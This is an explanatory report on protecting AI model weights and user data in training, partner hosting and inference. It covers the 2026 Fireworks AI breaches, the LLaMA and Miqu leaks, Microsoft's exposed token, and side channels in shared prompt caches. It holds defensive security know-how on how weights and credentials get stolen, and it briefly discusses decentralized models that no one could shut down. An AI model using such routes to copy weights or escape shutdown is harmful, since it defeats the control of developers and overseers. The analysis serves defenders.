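The coding company Cursor used deltas in production for a model with one trillion parameters. Its training machines uploaded a few gigabytes of compressed changes to a shared storage bucket at every training step, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Inference clusters in the United States and Europe, run with the hosting company Fireworks AI, downloaded the changes and rebuilt the full weights. These clusters needed no direct connection to the training cluster, which helped isolate it. However, the arrangement relied on a second company and a storage service to protect the newest version of the model. Anyone who could write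 to the bucket might be able to affect every cluster that used it, so write access had to be controlled as carefully as read access.

Rollout machines may hold the most concentrated copies in the job. At one byte per parameter, all the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model fit on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which have about 1.5 TB of memory in total. A developer that focuses its security on the larger training cluster may leave complete models on less protected machines.

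### What splitting protects

A single shard cannot generate text by itself. Each layer works on the output of the layer before it, so a machine with eight of 126 layers needs the other layers to supply its input and turn its results into text. A slice from tensor parallelism is even less useful, because it can do only part of each calculation.

Partial weights can still be valuable. The sizes of the tables reveal details of the architecture, and a competitor could in principle start training with the layers it had instead of random numbers. How much training this would save probably depends on which parts are missing and how well the rest can adapt to replacements, so a shard's value need not be proportional to its size.

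Splitting the weights therefore protects against someone who has access to only one machine. A technician who removed a single server from the Llama 3 405B job would have about a sixteenth of the model. This protection is absent when each GPU holds all the weights, as under ZeRO-2. Small models may not need splitting. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, takes up about 16 GB and fits on one GPU.

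However, administrators and central services usually manage the whole job. At Meta, one scheduler assigned training jobs to machines, and one file system stored the checkpoints. ByteDance's central controller communicates with a program that runs alongside each training job and can replace the training code across 16,384 GPUs in about a minute. The controller needs this access to keep the job running. ByteDance records every code change in a database so that engineers can trace it. Splitting a model into more shards does little to protect it from someone whose account controls such a service.

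Dividing access among people and accounts therefore matters more than splitting the weights among chips. A developer could separate the right to schedule a job from the right to read its memory or change its code, and require a second person to approve emergency access. Without such limits, splitting the weights mainly protects against the loss of individual machines.

### Traffic between machines

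Splitting a model also puts much of it on the network, because machines exchange shards of weights, gradients and intermediate results at every step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calculates that even a moderately sized model, with 32 billion parameters, has 128 GB of 32-bit gradients, so exchanging them in full among four trainers moves hundreds of gigabytes per round.

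Training clusters commonly move this data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory with little work by either processor. Controlling network access is therefore important for integrity as well as secrecy.

Oracle has publicly described how it protects cloud clusters that use InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputing. Customers have full control of the machines they rent, so Oracle enforces these protections outside the customer's software. Each customer's cluster has its own network partition. The network adapter and the switch connected to it reject traffic from outside the partition, and the adapter accepts only firmware with a valid signature. The network's central manager disables any link that does not match its map of every device and cable, which is based on factory records. Each device has its own management key, which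 changes daily.

Nvidia's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* recommends similar measures and says that fixed hardware identifiers make impersonation "nearly impossible". Oracle also checks the identifiers against its map, which seems safer when outsiders control the machines. Nvidia offers preset security profiles, with a basic one for clusters used by a single organization and stricter ones for shared clouds. A laboratory with its own cluster might still reasonably choose a stricter profile, since an intruder could already be inside the cluster.

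A partition stops one customer's machines from communicating with another's, but machines within a job can still communicate because they have to exchange shards to train the model. Nvidia says InfiniBand's access keys "don't encrypt data", so keeping the traffic secret requires a separate measure. Oracle's control system assigns machines to partitions, so the isolation can be no more trustworthy than that system and the people who run it.

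### Training across the internet

All these protections depend on one organization, or a few under contract, controlling the machines. Some developers instead train models on computers that belong to volunteers or strangers.

#### INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. Training stayed on a trusted cluster while contributors around the world produced the rollouts. Each inference worker received the full weights. Prime Intellect released the model openly, so the main risk was that workers would use the wrong weights or submit false results.

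The training cluster sent each new version of the weights to trusted relay servers, and workers downloaded it from there in pieces. Broadcasting the 62 GB took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 megabits per second. The relay servers kept only the last five versions and accepted connections only from known, active workers.

After assembling the pieces, each worker computed a SHA-256 checksum, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes, and compared it with the value from the training cluster. If the two differed, the worker discarded the file and waited for the next version. This check detects damage and tampering as long as the reference value is genuine. Unlike a signature, a checksum does not show who approved the file, so the design also depends on trust in the relay servers.

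A worker could download the correct weights and still not use them properly, so workers also submitted compact records of the model's internal results. A trusted validator recomputed these results and compared them with the records. It could do this up to 100 times faster than the worker had generated the text, and it could detect whether the worker had used an altered or more heavily compressed model.

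Prime Intellect considered letting workers pass weights directly to each other but rejected the idea, partly because it would expose their network addresses to one another. Its central orchestrator, which assigns the work, remained a potential single point of failure. The company planned to replace the orchestrator with a peer-to-peer system, but would first have to solve the security problems that had led it to centralize the weights.

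#### Pluralis and weights that nobody holds

The research laboratory Pluralis wants many participants to train, serve and own models together. Contributors need to recover their costs, but they could not sell access to a model that any participant could copy and run alone. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which each participant holds only one pipeline stage and no one ever has the full weights.

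Splitting the model would not be enough, because a participant might hold different stages at different times. The system therefore keeps changing the weights in ways that leave the model's answers the same. Suppose one stage ends with a table of weights *V* and the next begins with a table *U*. The participants choose a random matrix *T* that has an inverse, replace *V* with *VT* and *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*, and then discard *T*. The combined calculation is unchanged, since

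(*VT*)(*T*⁻¹*U*) = *VU*

but a new version of one stage no longer fits an old version of the other. The system repeats the change at regular intervals, so stages from different times do not form a working model.

The researchers tested this on models with 0.5 billion and one billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text almost exactly as well as before. Making one change every 30 seconds slowed inference by 3% and increased GPU memory use by 10%, while training took 1.6% longer. When they tried to make mismatched stages work together through further training, it took at least 60% as many tokens as training from scratch.

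The small overhead is good evidence that the method is practical for models of this size, but the evidence for secrecy is weaker. The 60% result leaves open a saving of up to 40%, or $40 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) sets a stricter standard, under which extracting a model must take more computing power than training it from scratch. The experiments do not show that the method meets this standard, and the results may not carry over to models a thousand times larger.

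The method also assumes that any attacker controls only a small share of the computing power and, as Long and colleagues acknowledge, that the system keeps few replicas of each stage. Keeping few replicas could be difficult for a successful model, because serving more users normally requires more replicas. A large cloud company or a group of cooperating participants might control more than a small share of the computing power.

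Keeping the full weights secret from every participant makes other kinds of protection harder. An ordinary checkpoint would put the full weights back in one place, so the system would need a way to save and restore the stages separately. No single participant could keep a complete trusted copy to compare with the running model or to restore after tampering. The 2024 paper also acknowledges that such a network cannot assume its members will behave well and would need to verify their calculations. The "No-Off Problem" in its title is that no single party could shut down a model trained and run this way, even if it proved dangerous.

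## Backups, development machines and copies held by other companies

Many copies of a model are stored outside the clusters that train and serve it, on systems with other administrators and purposes. The two best-known leaks of weights, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, both began with copies that the developers had given to outsiders. In October 2026, intruders at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, accessed parts of its customers' models.

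### How weights leave the main cluster

Backup software copies whatever files an administrator selects, and it handles a model like any other large file. The US government's cybersecurity agency has long recommended keeping three copies of important data, on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another site. Under that rule, a 14 TB checkpoint takes up 42 TB across at least two sites. Many storage services can also keep earlier versions of a file after someone overwrites or deletes it, and some mirror everything in a second region. An engineer who deletes a checkpoint from the training store may therefore leave behind several copies that nobody on the training team ever sees.

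Backups of personal computers are harder to keep track of because they contain whatever the user had on disk. A researcher's backup can hold a model along with saved passwords and private messages, and can still exist years after the researcher has left the company.

Researchers constantly install software on their development machines, run unfamiliar code and connect to other systems, so the machines need fairly loose rules to be useful. Companies sometimes rent these machines from a different cloud provider than the one that hosts their main cluster, and their security staff may know the second provider's systems less well.

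Evaluation systems hold the weights and often keys to outside services, such as a second model that grades the answers. External testers usually send questions to the developer's servers and get back only answers. But tests that examine a model's internal calculations require the weights, so the developer has to send out a copy or let the testers work on its own machines.

Developers who sell access through cloud companies place weights on those companies' systems too. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, a service that offers models from many developers, Amazon runs a separate account for each developer in every region where Bedrock operates, copies the developer's model and software into it, and gives the developer no access. This keeps customers' questions private from the developer, but the developer must rely on Amazon to know who has accessed the account. A laboratory's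 security policy has to specify whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders.

Some customers want to run a model on their own hardware, and a young company may give them early versions to win their business. A contract can forbid customers to share the files, but after delivery the developer no longer controls who opens them.

Governments make similar demands for secret work. Microsoft said in 2024 that it was running GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies, and in January 2025 OpenAI announced it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Isolation makes a copy much harder to steal remotely, but it also prevents the developer from monitoring or withdrawing the copy remotely, so the copy's security depends on the site's own guards and records.

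### The two intrusions at Fireworks AI

Fireworks runs open models for more than 10,000 customers and also trains models on their data. On October 6, 2026, the company found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to the security engineer David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, the intruder had read environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts, from evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Customers had used these variables to store API keys, which work like passwords between programs.

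Fireworks published its first notice on October 9, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. The company said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic. That was a weak assurance because the investigation was only three days old.

The second intrusion came through a supplier, a cloud company that hosted research and development machines for Fireworks. Attackers breached the supplier on October 23, and the next day an intruder used that access to run an unauthorized workload on the machines. 杨 writes that Fireworks detected this the same day and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since October 25. A Bloomberg report, republished as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), cites a person familiar with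 the matter who said the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

On November 9, 34 days after the first discovery, Fireworks published a much longer list of losses. The intruder had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". By then Fireworks had brought in Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

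Reports disagree about which intrusion reached the models. Bloomberg connects them to the inquiry into the early-October breach. KIberblick's German article *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) links them to October 24, while 杨 gives a single list for both intrusions. Two other summaries of the bulletin, David's and Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026), follow Bloomberg's order, listing the models among the first findings and then describing October 24 as a further event. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) quotes a passage of the bulletin in which the company attributes "additional customer data impact" to the second intrusion without naming models. The misused credentials are therefore the likelier route to the models, but "additional customer data impact" could also include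 model files.

The lesson for other companies depends on the answer. If the credentials gave access to the models, the weakness was how much one set of internal accounts could reach. If the models were on the development machines, Fireworks had put or left customers' weights on machines hosted by another company.

The word "incomplete" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the models had not finished training, which is how 杨 translates it, or that the intruder obtained only some of the files of finished models. A model with missing layers would not run, unlike one that was only partly trained. Fireworks has not published the number, size or owners of the models. Since it specializes in open models, many of the weights its customers keep there are probably adapted from public ones. If so, a thief would gain mainly what the customer's own data and training had added.

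The intruders may not have been looking for weights. Fireworks linked the attack to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models, a practice called LLMjacking. Buyers run the models at the victim's expense. Greig reports that Google's security researchers had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. A group in this business needs working API keys more than weights, which it would have to run on its own chips. According to Bloomberg, the evidence for the group's involvement concerned the early-October incident, and Fireworks did not say who was behind the later one.

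In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (2026), Read and McCarthy of the security company Wiz counted at least nine such platforms that disclosed incidents that month. Three of them, including Fireworks, blamed stolen credentials. Wiz tracked two stolen keys belonging to its customers and found that someone had tested each within 30 minutes of the reported theft, so canceling keys the next day may be too late.

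### What happened to Uber, Notion and Cursor

Three Fireworks customers published notices of their own. None of them reported stolen weights, but the notices show how owners learn about the loss of data held by another company and how they try to limit it.

Uber had built a separate cloud environment for its vendor. On October 7, the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse, someone used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence records there. David reports that Uber's alerts never fired. The vendor told Uber on October 9, and Uber cut the data connections the same day. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026) reports that Uber's notice to California's attorney general referred only to a service provider. The news site TechCrunch identified the provider as Fireworks. Early filings in three states listed about 7,870 people. Lilly reports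 in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026) that the number later grew to more than 149,000.

Fireworks notified Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, on November 2, nine days after the second intrusion. At first, Notion seemed to have lost only synthetic test data. It disconnected its systems by the morning of November 3 and deleted all its data at Fireworks on November 4. Fireworks warned on November 6 that customer data might be involved, and on November 8 it confirmed which dataset the intruder had taken. The dataset contained transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI assistant and affected fewer than 1% of workspaces, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). Most of the transcripts did not identify the author or the workspace.

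Fireworks had promised in its contract not to keep Notion's data. Notion found during its investigation that the Fireworks services it used had kept the data anyway, KIberblick reports. Fireworks says its inference service stores nothing by default and that the attack did not affect that service. Both statements could be true if Notion's data passed through another service or a different setting, but neither company has explained the discrepancy. A similar clause requiring the deletion of model weights would give a developer a legal claim, and perhaps compensation, but it would not show that the files were gone.

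The intrusion at Cursor spread the furthest. Cursor, a coding company, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket that the two used to share data. An intruder obtained the key and copied records of coding sessions, most of them from 2025, that Cursor was allowed to use for training. A small number of the records still contained credentials. Starting with these, the intruder reached some of Cursor's business software, archived source code and customer support messages. On October 29, the intruder used another stolen credential to place a malicious copy of an extension for Anthropic's Claude Code in the cache of Cursor's extension marketplace. The copy was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received it, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*.

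The notice does not say whether this bucket also carried the weight updates for Cursor's Composer 2 model, and it does not list model weights as either exposed or safe. The stolen key only allowed reading, so the thief could have used it to copy any weights stored there but not to change them.

Fireworks revoked the affected credentials and service accounts, removed unnecessary privileges, and tightened network access and logging. It also temporarily disabled batch inference and self-service uploads and downloads of training datasets, and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment. Notion stopped using Fireworks to run open models, turned off the feature that had produced the transcripts, and announced an audit of its most important suppliers. Cursor moved its inference elsewhere, replaced all credentials in its internal systems, expanded its scanning for stored secrets and, where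 suppliers allowed it, restricted keys to work only from their intended location.

That last measure makes a stolen key much less useful outside the vendor's own network, because the key works only from there. Changing passwords and keys after a theft leaves the new ones just as useful to the next thief. The network restriction offers little protection, however, against an intruder who is already inside that network.

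### Microsoft's 38 terabytes

The oldest of these exposures lasted almost three years and required no break-in. In September 2023, Wiz disclosed that Microsoft's AI researchers had published a link on the code-sharing site GitHub for downloading image-recognition models. The link gave the public access to the researchers' entire storage account, which also held 38 TB of private data, including backups of two workstations. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Microsoft said that the workstations had belonged to two former employees and that no customer data was exposed.

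The link contained a shared access signature, a token that Microsoft's Azure cloud accepts in place of a login. A user can create one entirely on their own computer by signing a list of permissions with the storage account's secret key. Azure checks the signature and grants the listed permissions to whoever presents the token. Azure kept no record of tokens created this way, so an administrator could not look up how many existed. To cancel one, the administrator had to replace the secret key, which also cancelled every other token signed with it.

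The researchers first published such a token in July 2020. It was due to expire in October 2021, but they renewed it that month for another 30 years. It let the holder change and delete files as well as read them, so an outsider could have altered the models the public was downloading. Wiz reported the problem on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the token two days later. Microsoft's scanner had found the link earlier, but the company had dismissed it as a false alarm. Afterwards, Microsoft extended the scanning to tokens with very long lifetimes or overly broad permissions.

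Neither company mentioned private model weights among the 38 TB, and nobody has shown that anyone apart from Wiz found the data. For a laboratory that keeps valuable models, the backups are the most worrying part of the case, because restricting who can log in to a researcher's computer is of little use if a complete copy of its disk sits in a storage account that somebody later makes accessible for another purpose.

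### The leaks of LLaMA and a Mistral model

Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, on February 24, 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied, after reviewing each application. On March 3, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan to a torrent, a download that users pass on directly from one computer to another. It contained all four sizes of the model, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and came to about 219 GiB. This is what the weights alone should occupy at 16-bit precision:

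117.4 billion parameters × 2 bytes ≈ 235 GB ≈ 219 GiB

The files were therefore too small to include optimizer state. About a week later, a programmer published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop.

The copy apparently came from someone who had received it through Meta's approval process, or had got around that process, rather than from an intrusion into Meta's systems. Every additional recipient made such a leak more likely. If each of 1,000 recipients had only a 0.1% chance of leaking the files, and their decisions were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be

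1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why screening each applicant carefully offers limited protection when the group is large. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but this could not stop the torrent. In July 2023, it released Llama 2 for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. By then, Meta had largely stopped trying to keep the weights of these models within an approved group.

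On January 28, 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's best models, which the company then offered only as a service. Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of the company's older models. To start working with a few customers quickly, Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2.

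Mensch wrote that pretraining had finished on the day the company released Mistral 7B, in late September 2023, so the customer could have had the finished model for at most about four months before it appeared online. The leaked copy was quantized, meaning each weight was stored in fewer bits. The largest uploaded file was under 50 GB, compared with the 140 GB needed at 16-bit precision. Quantization usually lowers quality somewhat, but it also made the model easier to move and run. Other users soon converted the weights back to 16 bits so they could train them further.

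The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a model or its source. If a developer gives each customer a differently marked copy, it can tell whose copy leaked. Mensch did not say whether Mistral had done this or how it had identified the customer. He suggested on the model's page that the uploader might credit Mistral, rather than demanding that Hugging Face remove the files. He announced no change to how Mistral shares models with customers.

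### How exposures come to light

The owners in these cases mostly learned of the exposure from somebody else.

| What was exposed | When the exposure began | When the owner learned of it | How the owner learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's workstation backups and other private files | July 2020 | June 2023 | Report from Wiz |
| Meta's LLaMA weights | By March 3, 2023 | Within days | Public download |
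| Mistral's customer model | By January 28, 2024 | Within three days | Public download |
| Uber's driver records | October 7, 2026 | October 9, 2026 | Notice from the vendor |
| Notion's chat transcripts | Not published | November 2–8, 2026 | Notices from Fireworks |
| Cursor's session records | Not published | By October 29, 2026 | Cursor's own monitoring |

Both leaks of complete models became known because someone published the files. A competitor or intelligence service that stole weights would have good reason to keep them private, and the owner would see nothing missing because it would still have its own copy. Uber's losses became public because US states require companies to report stolen personal data, but those laws do not cover a file that contains only weights. The public record therefore over-represents thieves who publish what they take, and it probably includes few of the thefts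 that would matter most for security. It cannot be used to estimate how many of those thefts there have been.

It is also weak evidence of how well the largest laboratories protect their models. Fireworks hosts other companies' models, the Microsoft data came from a research team that was sharing public models, and Meta and Mistral had deliberately given out the copies that leaked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reported no comparable leak of their leading models' weights. This could be because their defences work, but a theft could also have gone undetected.

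The cases also do not show that copies held by partners are generally less safe than those inside a developer's own systems. Companies with many customers must send many notices after a breach, while a laboratory that discovers an intrusion into its development machines may have nobody to notify. Counting published incidents would therefore make hosting companies look worse even if both were attacked equally often.

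### Broad credentials and copies without an owner

Several of the exposures happened because one credential gave access to far more than its user needed. Microsoft's researchers wanted to share a few models but shared a whole account. At Fireworks, internal credentials gave access to the accounts of several customers. In July 2026, an intruder at Hugging Face also obtained several credentials used by the company's services, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

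Cursor's key gave much narrower access, but the damage still spread because the bucket it opened contained more credentials. A developer that limits a partner's access to a single folder of weights therefore has to check what else the folder contains. Training logs, configuration files and evaluation records can all contain keys. Removing the keys before sharing the folder takes little work compared with replacing every credential in the company afterwards.

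Several of these problems were worse because credentials or data lasted a long time. The Microsoft token would have worked until 2051, and Cursor's bucket still held session records from the previous year. Temporary credentials that expire after each job would limit such exposures, although they would have to last as long as the job. They would not help against an intruder who can keep requesting new ones, which is why Fireworks also removed excess privileges from its accounts and blocked the attacker from creating more credentials.

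Some of the exposed files no longer had an obvious purpose. Two people's backups remained at Microsoft after they had left the company, and Fireworks held transcripts that Notion believed it had not kept. A developer could reduce this risk for weights by keeping a register of every copy's location, holder, version, purpose and deletion date, along with the credentials that open it. The developer would also have to check the register regularly against what is in storage. Searching for unusually large files would find most forgotten checkpoints, since few other files in an office system take up terabytes. This would be less reliable for a compressed model like Mistral's, which is no bigger than some video files.

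A register is most useful when something goes wrong. Notion depended on Fireworks to learn which of its data the intruder had taken, and this took six days from the first warning. A laboratory in the same position would need to know which version of a model its partner had, whether the files were complete, and which of its other systems trusted the partner's credentials. David recommends that customers practise cutting off a vendor quickly. Such a drill would also show whether the product keeps working without the vendor, which affects how readily managers will agree to disconnect the vendor after an early, uncertain warning.

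When an arrangement ends, the partner may delete its working copy but keep the weights in backups for months, or leave them on a development machine the contract does not cover. The developer can ask for written confirmation that the partner has deleted all of these copies, but it usually cannot inspect the machines and backups itself. For a valuable model, it may be safer for the developer to keep the files and let the customer send questions to its servers. If the customer must have a local copy, as on an isolated government network, the developer can supply only the files needed for inference and keep the full checkpoints on its own systems.

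## Copies and caches on the servers that answer users

Once a developer releases a model, its weights sit on servers that accept text, images and files from anyone with an account. Those servers hold weight caches, which are copies of the model, and KV caches, which contain data computed from users' text. Theft of a weight cache would mainly harm the developer, while exposure of a KV cache would mainly harm the users.

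### From a central store to chip memory

Providers usually keep the released files in a central object store such as Amazon's S3, and each new replica must load them into its GPUs' memory. AWS's *Fast model loading for AI inference on Amazon EKS* reports that loading a large language model of 60 to 200 GiB takes 80 to 460 seconds with default settings. Keeping copies closer to the GPUs shortens loading. Runpod's *Clear models, fast starts* describes a GPU cloud that checks the server's own disk first, then a storage volume shared across the data centre, and downloads from the original source only if neither has the files.

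| Place | Why providers keep a copy there | What normally removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Central object store | Every other copy comes from it | Someone deletes the version |
| Regional or data-centre storage | Many servers can load the model without a long-distance download | A new version or another model replaces it |
| A server's local disk | A new replica can start without using the network | The provider ends the deployment |
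| A server's main memory | It is faster than disk, and the files often pass through it on the way to the GPU | A restart, or another model that needs the space |
| GPU memory | The chips calculate with the weights from here | The replica stops |

AWS's *Model weights caching and image caching* describes the disk layer in one of Amazon's services. Before the replicas start, the software downloads the weights to every server eligible to run the model, so some servers may hold a complete copy of a model they are not running. New replicas go first to servers that already have the weights. Each deployment has its own directory, and the inference program can read the files but not change them. This protects the cached copy from tampering through that program, but a compromised program could still read the weights. Amazon's software deletes the files when the customer deletes the deployment. A server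 that breaks down before then needs its disk erased, as does a machine removed from a training run.

Newer tools skip some of these layers to save time. NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* gives the example of ten replicas of DeepSeek-V4 Pro, an 806 GiB model, which would download about 8 TiB of identical data if they started together. NVIDIA's tool can instead download the files once for the whole cluster, stream them to the GPUs without writing them to disk, or copy them directly from the GPUs of a replica that is already running. In NVIDIA's test, the last method delivered the weights in under ten seconds. Together with reusing compiled code, it cut the total start-up time from 8 minutes to 1 minute 44 seconds.

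Streaming and direct copying leave fewer copies of the weights on disks, where they could remain after the job ends. But they also let other machines load the model from any running replica, so the provider has to control which machines on the network may do so.

*Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured start-up times of 57 to 85 seconds for models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Loading the weights took only 5–11% of that time, and most of the rest went to compiling code and preparing the software. Amazon lists downloads among the main causes of slow starts, which is compatible with these results because the study tested small models whose files were already on the server's disk.

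Their own system, CAIRN, keeps one copy of the weights and compiled code in a pool of memory that all the servers in a cluster can read. In a test with two servers and an emulated pool, it cut start-up to between 11 and 21 seconds. Sharing a single copy reduces duplication but makes integrity more important, since an altered entry could affect every server that loads the model. CAIRN prevents changes to entries once a server has published them, a sensible precaution for the compiled code as well as the weights.

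### The size of a KV cache

For each token in a conversation, every attention layer of the model computes keys and values. The model uses the keys to find earlier tokens relevant to the current one, and the values to draw information from them. Since the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, the server stores them in a KV cache. *CrossPool* (2026) contrasts this cache with the weights, the other main use of GPU memory during inference. The weights have a fixed size and stay in place while the model is loaded, but the KV cache grows and shrinks as requests arrive and finish.

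In a standard model, the size of the KV cache in bytes is

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Each layer keeps several sets of them, called KV heads, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2-byte numbers, one token takes

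2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes ≈ 0.33 MB

A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 33 GB. The weights of the same model take 140 GB at 16-bit precision, so five such conversations need more memory than the weights.

This is one reason a popular model needs so many replicas. A machine with eight B200 GPUs and 1.5 TB of memory has room for the weights and about 40 conversations of 100,000 tokens. Serving 10,000 such conversations at once would take about 250 machines, each with at least one complete copy of the weights. Most conversations are much shorter, and many newer models store less per token, so real services need fewer machines. But the number of copies grows with the number of users, and processing speed also limits how many conversations each replica can handle.

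All these replicas depend on software that handles outsiders' requests. A training cluster can refuse connections from the public, but an inference service has to accept users' text and often their images and videos. A developer can put a gateway in front of the servers to check identities and limit requests, but the content of those requests still has to reach the program that holds the weights. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that the weights are also generally unencrypted in chip memory.

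Providers can free GPU memory by moving idle KV caches to main memory or solid-state drives. *HiState* (2026) assumes transfer speeds of 64 GB per second between main memory and the GPU, and 5 GB per second from a drive to main memory. At those speeds, the 33 GB cache would return to the GPU in half a second from main memory and in about seven seconds from a drive. Drives are cheap and large enough to keep the caches of old conversations for hours. Data derived from users' text, including any private documents they pasted in, can therefore remain on a server's drive long after it would have been cleared from memory, possibly beside the cached weights.

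### What audits found in shared prompt caches

Many requests begin with the same text, or prefix, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot. Prompt caching saves the KV cache for that prefix and reuses it when another request begins the same way. At the prices OpenAI charges for most of its recent models, processing the same prefix for ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, instead of ten times as much.

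*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that inference software normally looks up stored prefixes by their text alone, regardless of which customer sent them. If all customers share one cache, a customer may be able to learn that someone else recently sent a particular text. That could confirm, for example, that a rival uses a certain set of instructions or is working on a certain document.

Gu, Li and colleagues at Stanford tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They detected caching at eight, seven of which shared at least one model's cache among all their users. OpenAI was one of the seven because it shared the cache of a model that turns text into numbers for searching. Its chat model, like Anthropic's, shared caches only within a customer's organization, as the company's documentation stated.

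The researchers reported the results to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation. More providers probably cached prompts than the eight the audit detected. It missed DeepSeek, for instance, which openly offered caching and kept each user's cache separate.

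Gu and colleagues could not recover unknown prompts in practice. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that other researchers have reconstructed such prompts from shared caches in open-source inference software, but mostly in controlled settings. The established risk is therefore that someone who already has a text can check whether another customer used it, which is narrower than a general ability to read other people's conversations.

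By late 2025, direct customers of the large providers seemed better protected. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, found no cache sharing between accounts at OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks when he used them directly. Fireworks had been one of the seven providers in the Stanford audit. But sharing reappeared at all three when he reached them through OpenRouter, a service that forwards its customers' requests to many model providers. OpenRouter sent the requests under its own account, so each provider treated them as coming from a single customer. At Groq, every test request from a second account matched the first account's cached text, compared with 4.8% at OpenAI.

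Separation returned when customers gave OpenRouter their own keys for each provider. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see his code, but did not reply after he gave it access.

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness more widely. None of the five open-source relay programs they examined gave each customer a separate account with the provider by default. With a shared account, all five allowed one customer's requests to reuse another's cached text at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenRouter, the team found sharing for 12 of 28 model listings, which carried 33.7% of the token volume.

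On one OpenRouter route, the researchers also recovered a short test text of their own from the cache. The text was eight words long, with each word chosen from a known list of four, so it was far easier to recover than a real message or password. They found no stable production setting in which they could extract arbitrary text.

### Cache separation, expiry and their cost

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft now publish rules on who can share a cache and for how long. The table draws on OpenAI's guide, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and Microsoft's *Prompt caching*.

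| Provider | Who can share cached text | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organization, within one processing region | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours on recent models, as the customer chooses; 24 hours at most |
| Anthropic | One workspace within an organization, or the whole organization on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service | 5 minutes or 1 hour, renewed with each use |
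| Microsoft (Azure) | One subscription | At most 1 hour after the last use in memory, or up to 24 hours with extended retention |

OpenAI may store the keys and values in encrypted form on drives attached to the GPU servers. Anthropic keeps them in memory and deletes them promptly after they expire.

Deleting cached text sooner shortens the time in which it could be exposed, but the service then has to process the same text again more often. A user who returns to a long conversation after lunch may wait longer for the first reply because the cache has expired. On recent OpenAI models, customers pay 1.25 times the ordinary input price to write text to the cache for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours. OpenAI does not let customers clear the cache manually, so someone who sends a confidential document by mistake has to wait for the cached copy to expire.

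Giving each customer a separate cache prevents one customer's text from directly affecting another's requests. Gu and colleagues expected this to preserve much of the speed, since different users would rarely send the same long text. That assumption is weaker for coding agents, which start every request with thousands of tokens of identical public instructions. When Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests with such instructions, the estimated cost with full separation was 2.29 to 3.14 times that of a fully shared cache. Sharing only the public instructions and separating everything after them raised the estimated cost by only 1.7–2.5% over a fully shared cache.

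The cheaper design seems better for most services, but the operator must correctly identify what is public. A template that looks generic could contain a customer's name or a retrieved document, so Sun and colleagues treat all such inserted text as private by default.

Other systems try to decide automatically what can be shared. SafeKV, which *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes, treats every new entry as private until a series of checks finds no sensitive content. The checks begin with rules for 34 categories of information and pass doubtful cases to language models. *CachePrune* (2026) excludes sensitive passages and shares the text around them, and reports substantial gains over an existing system. Both approaches are only as reliable as their detectors, and a rule that recognizes telephone numbers may miss a mention of an unannounced merger.

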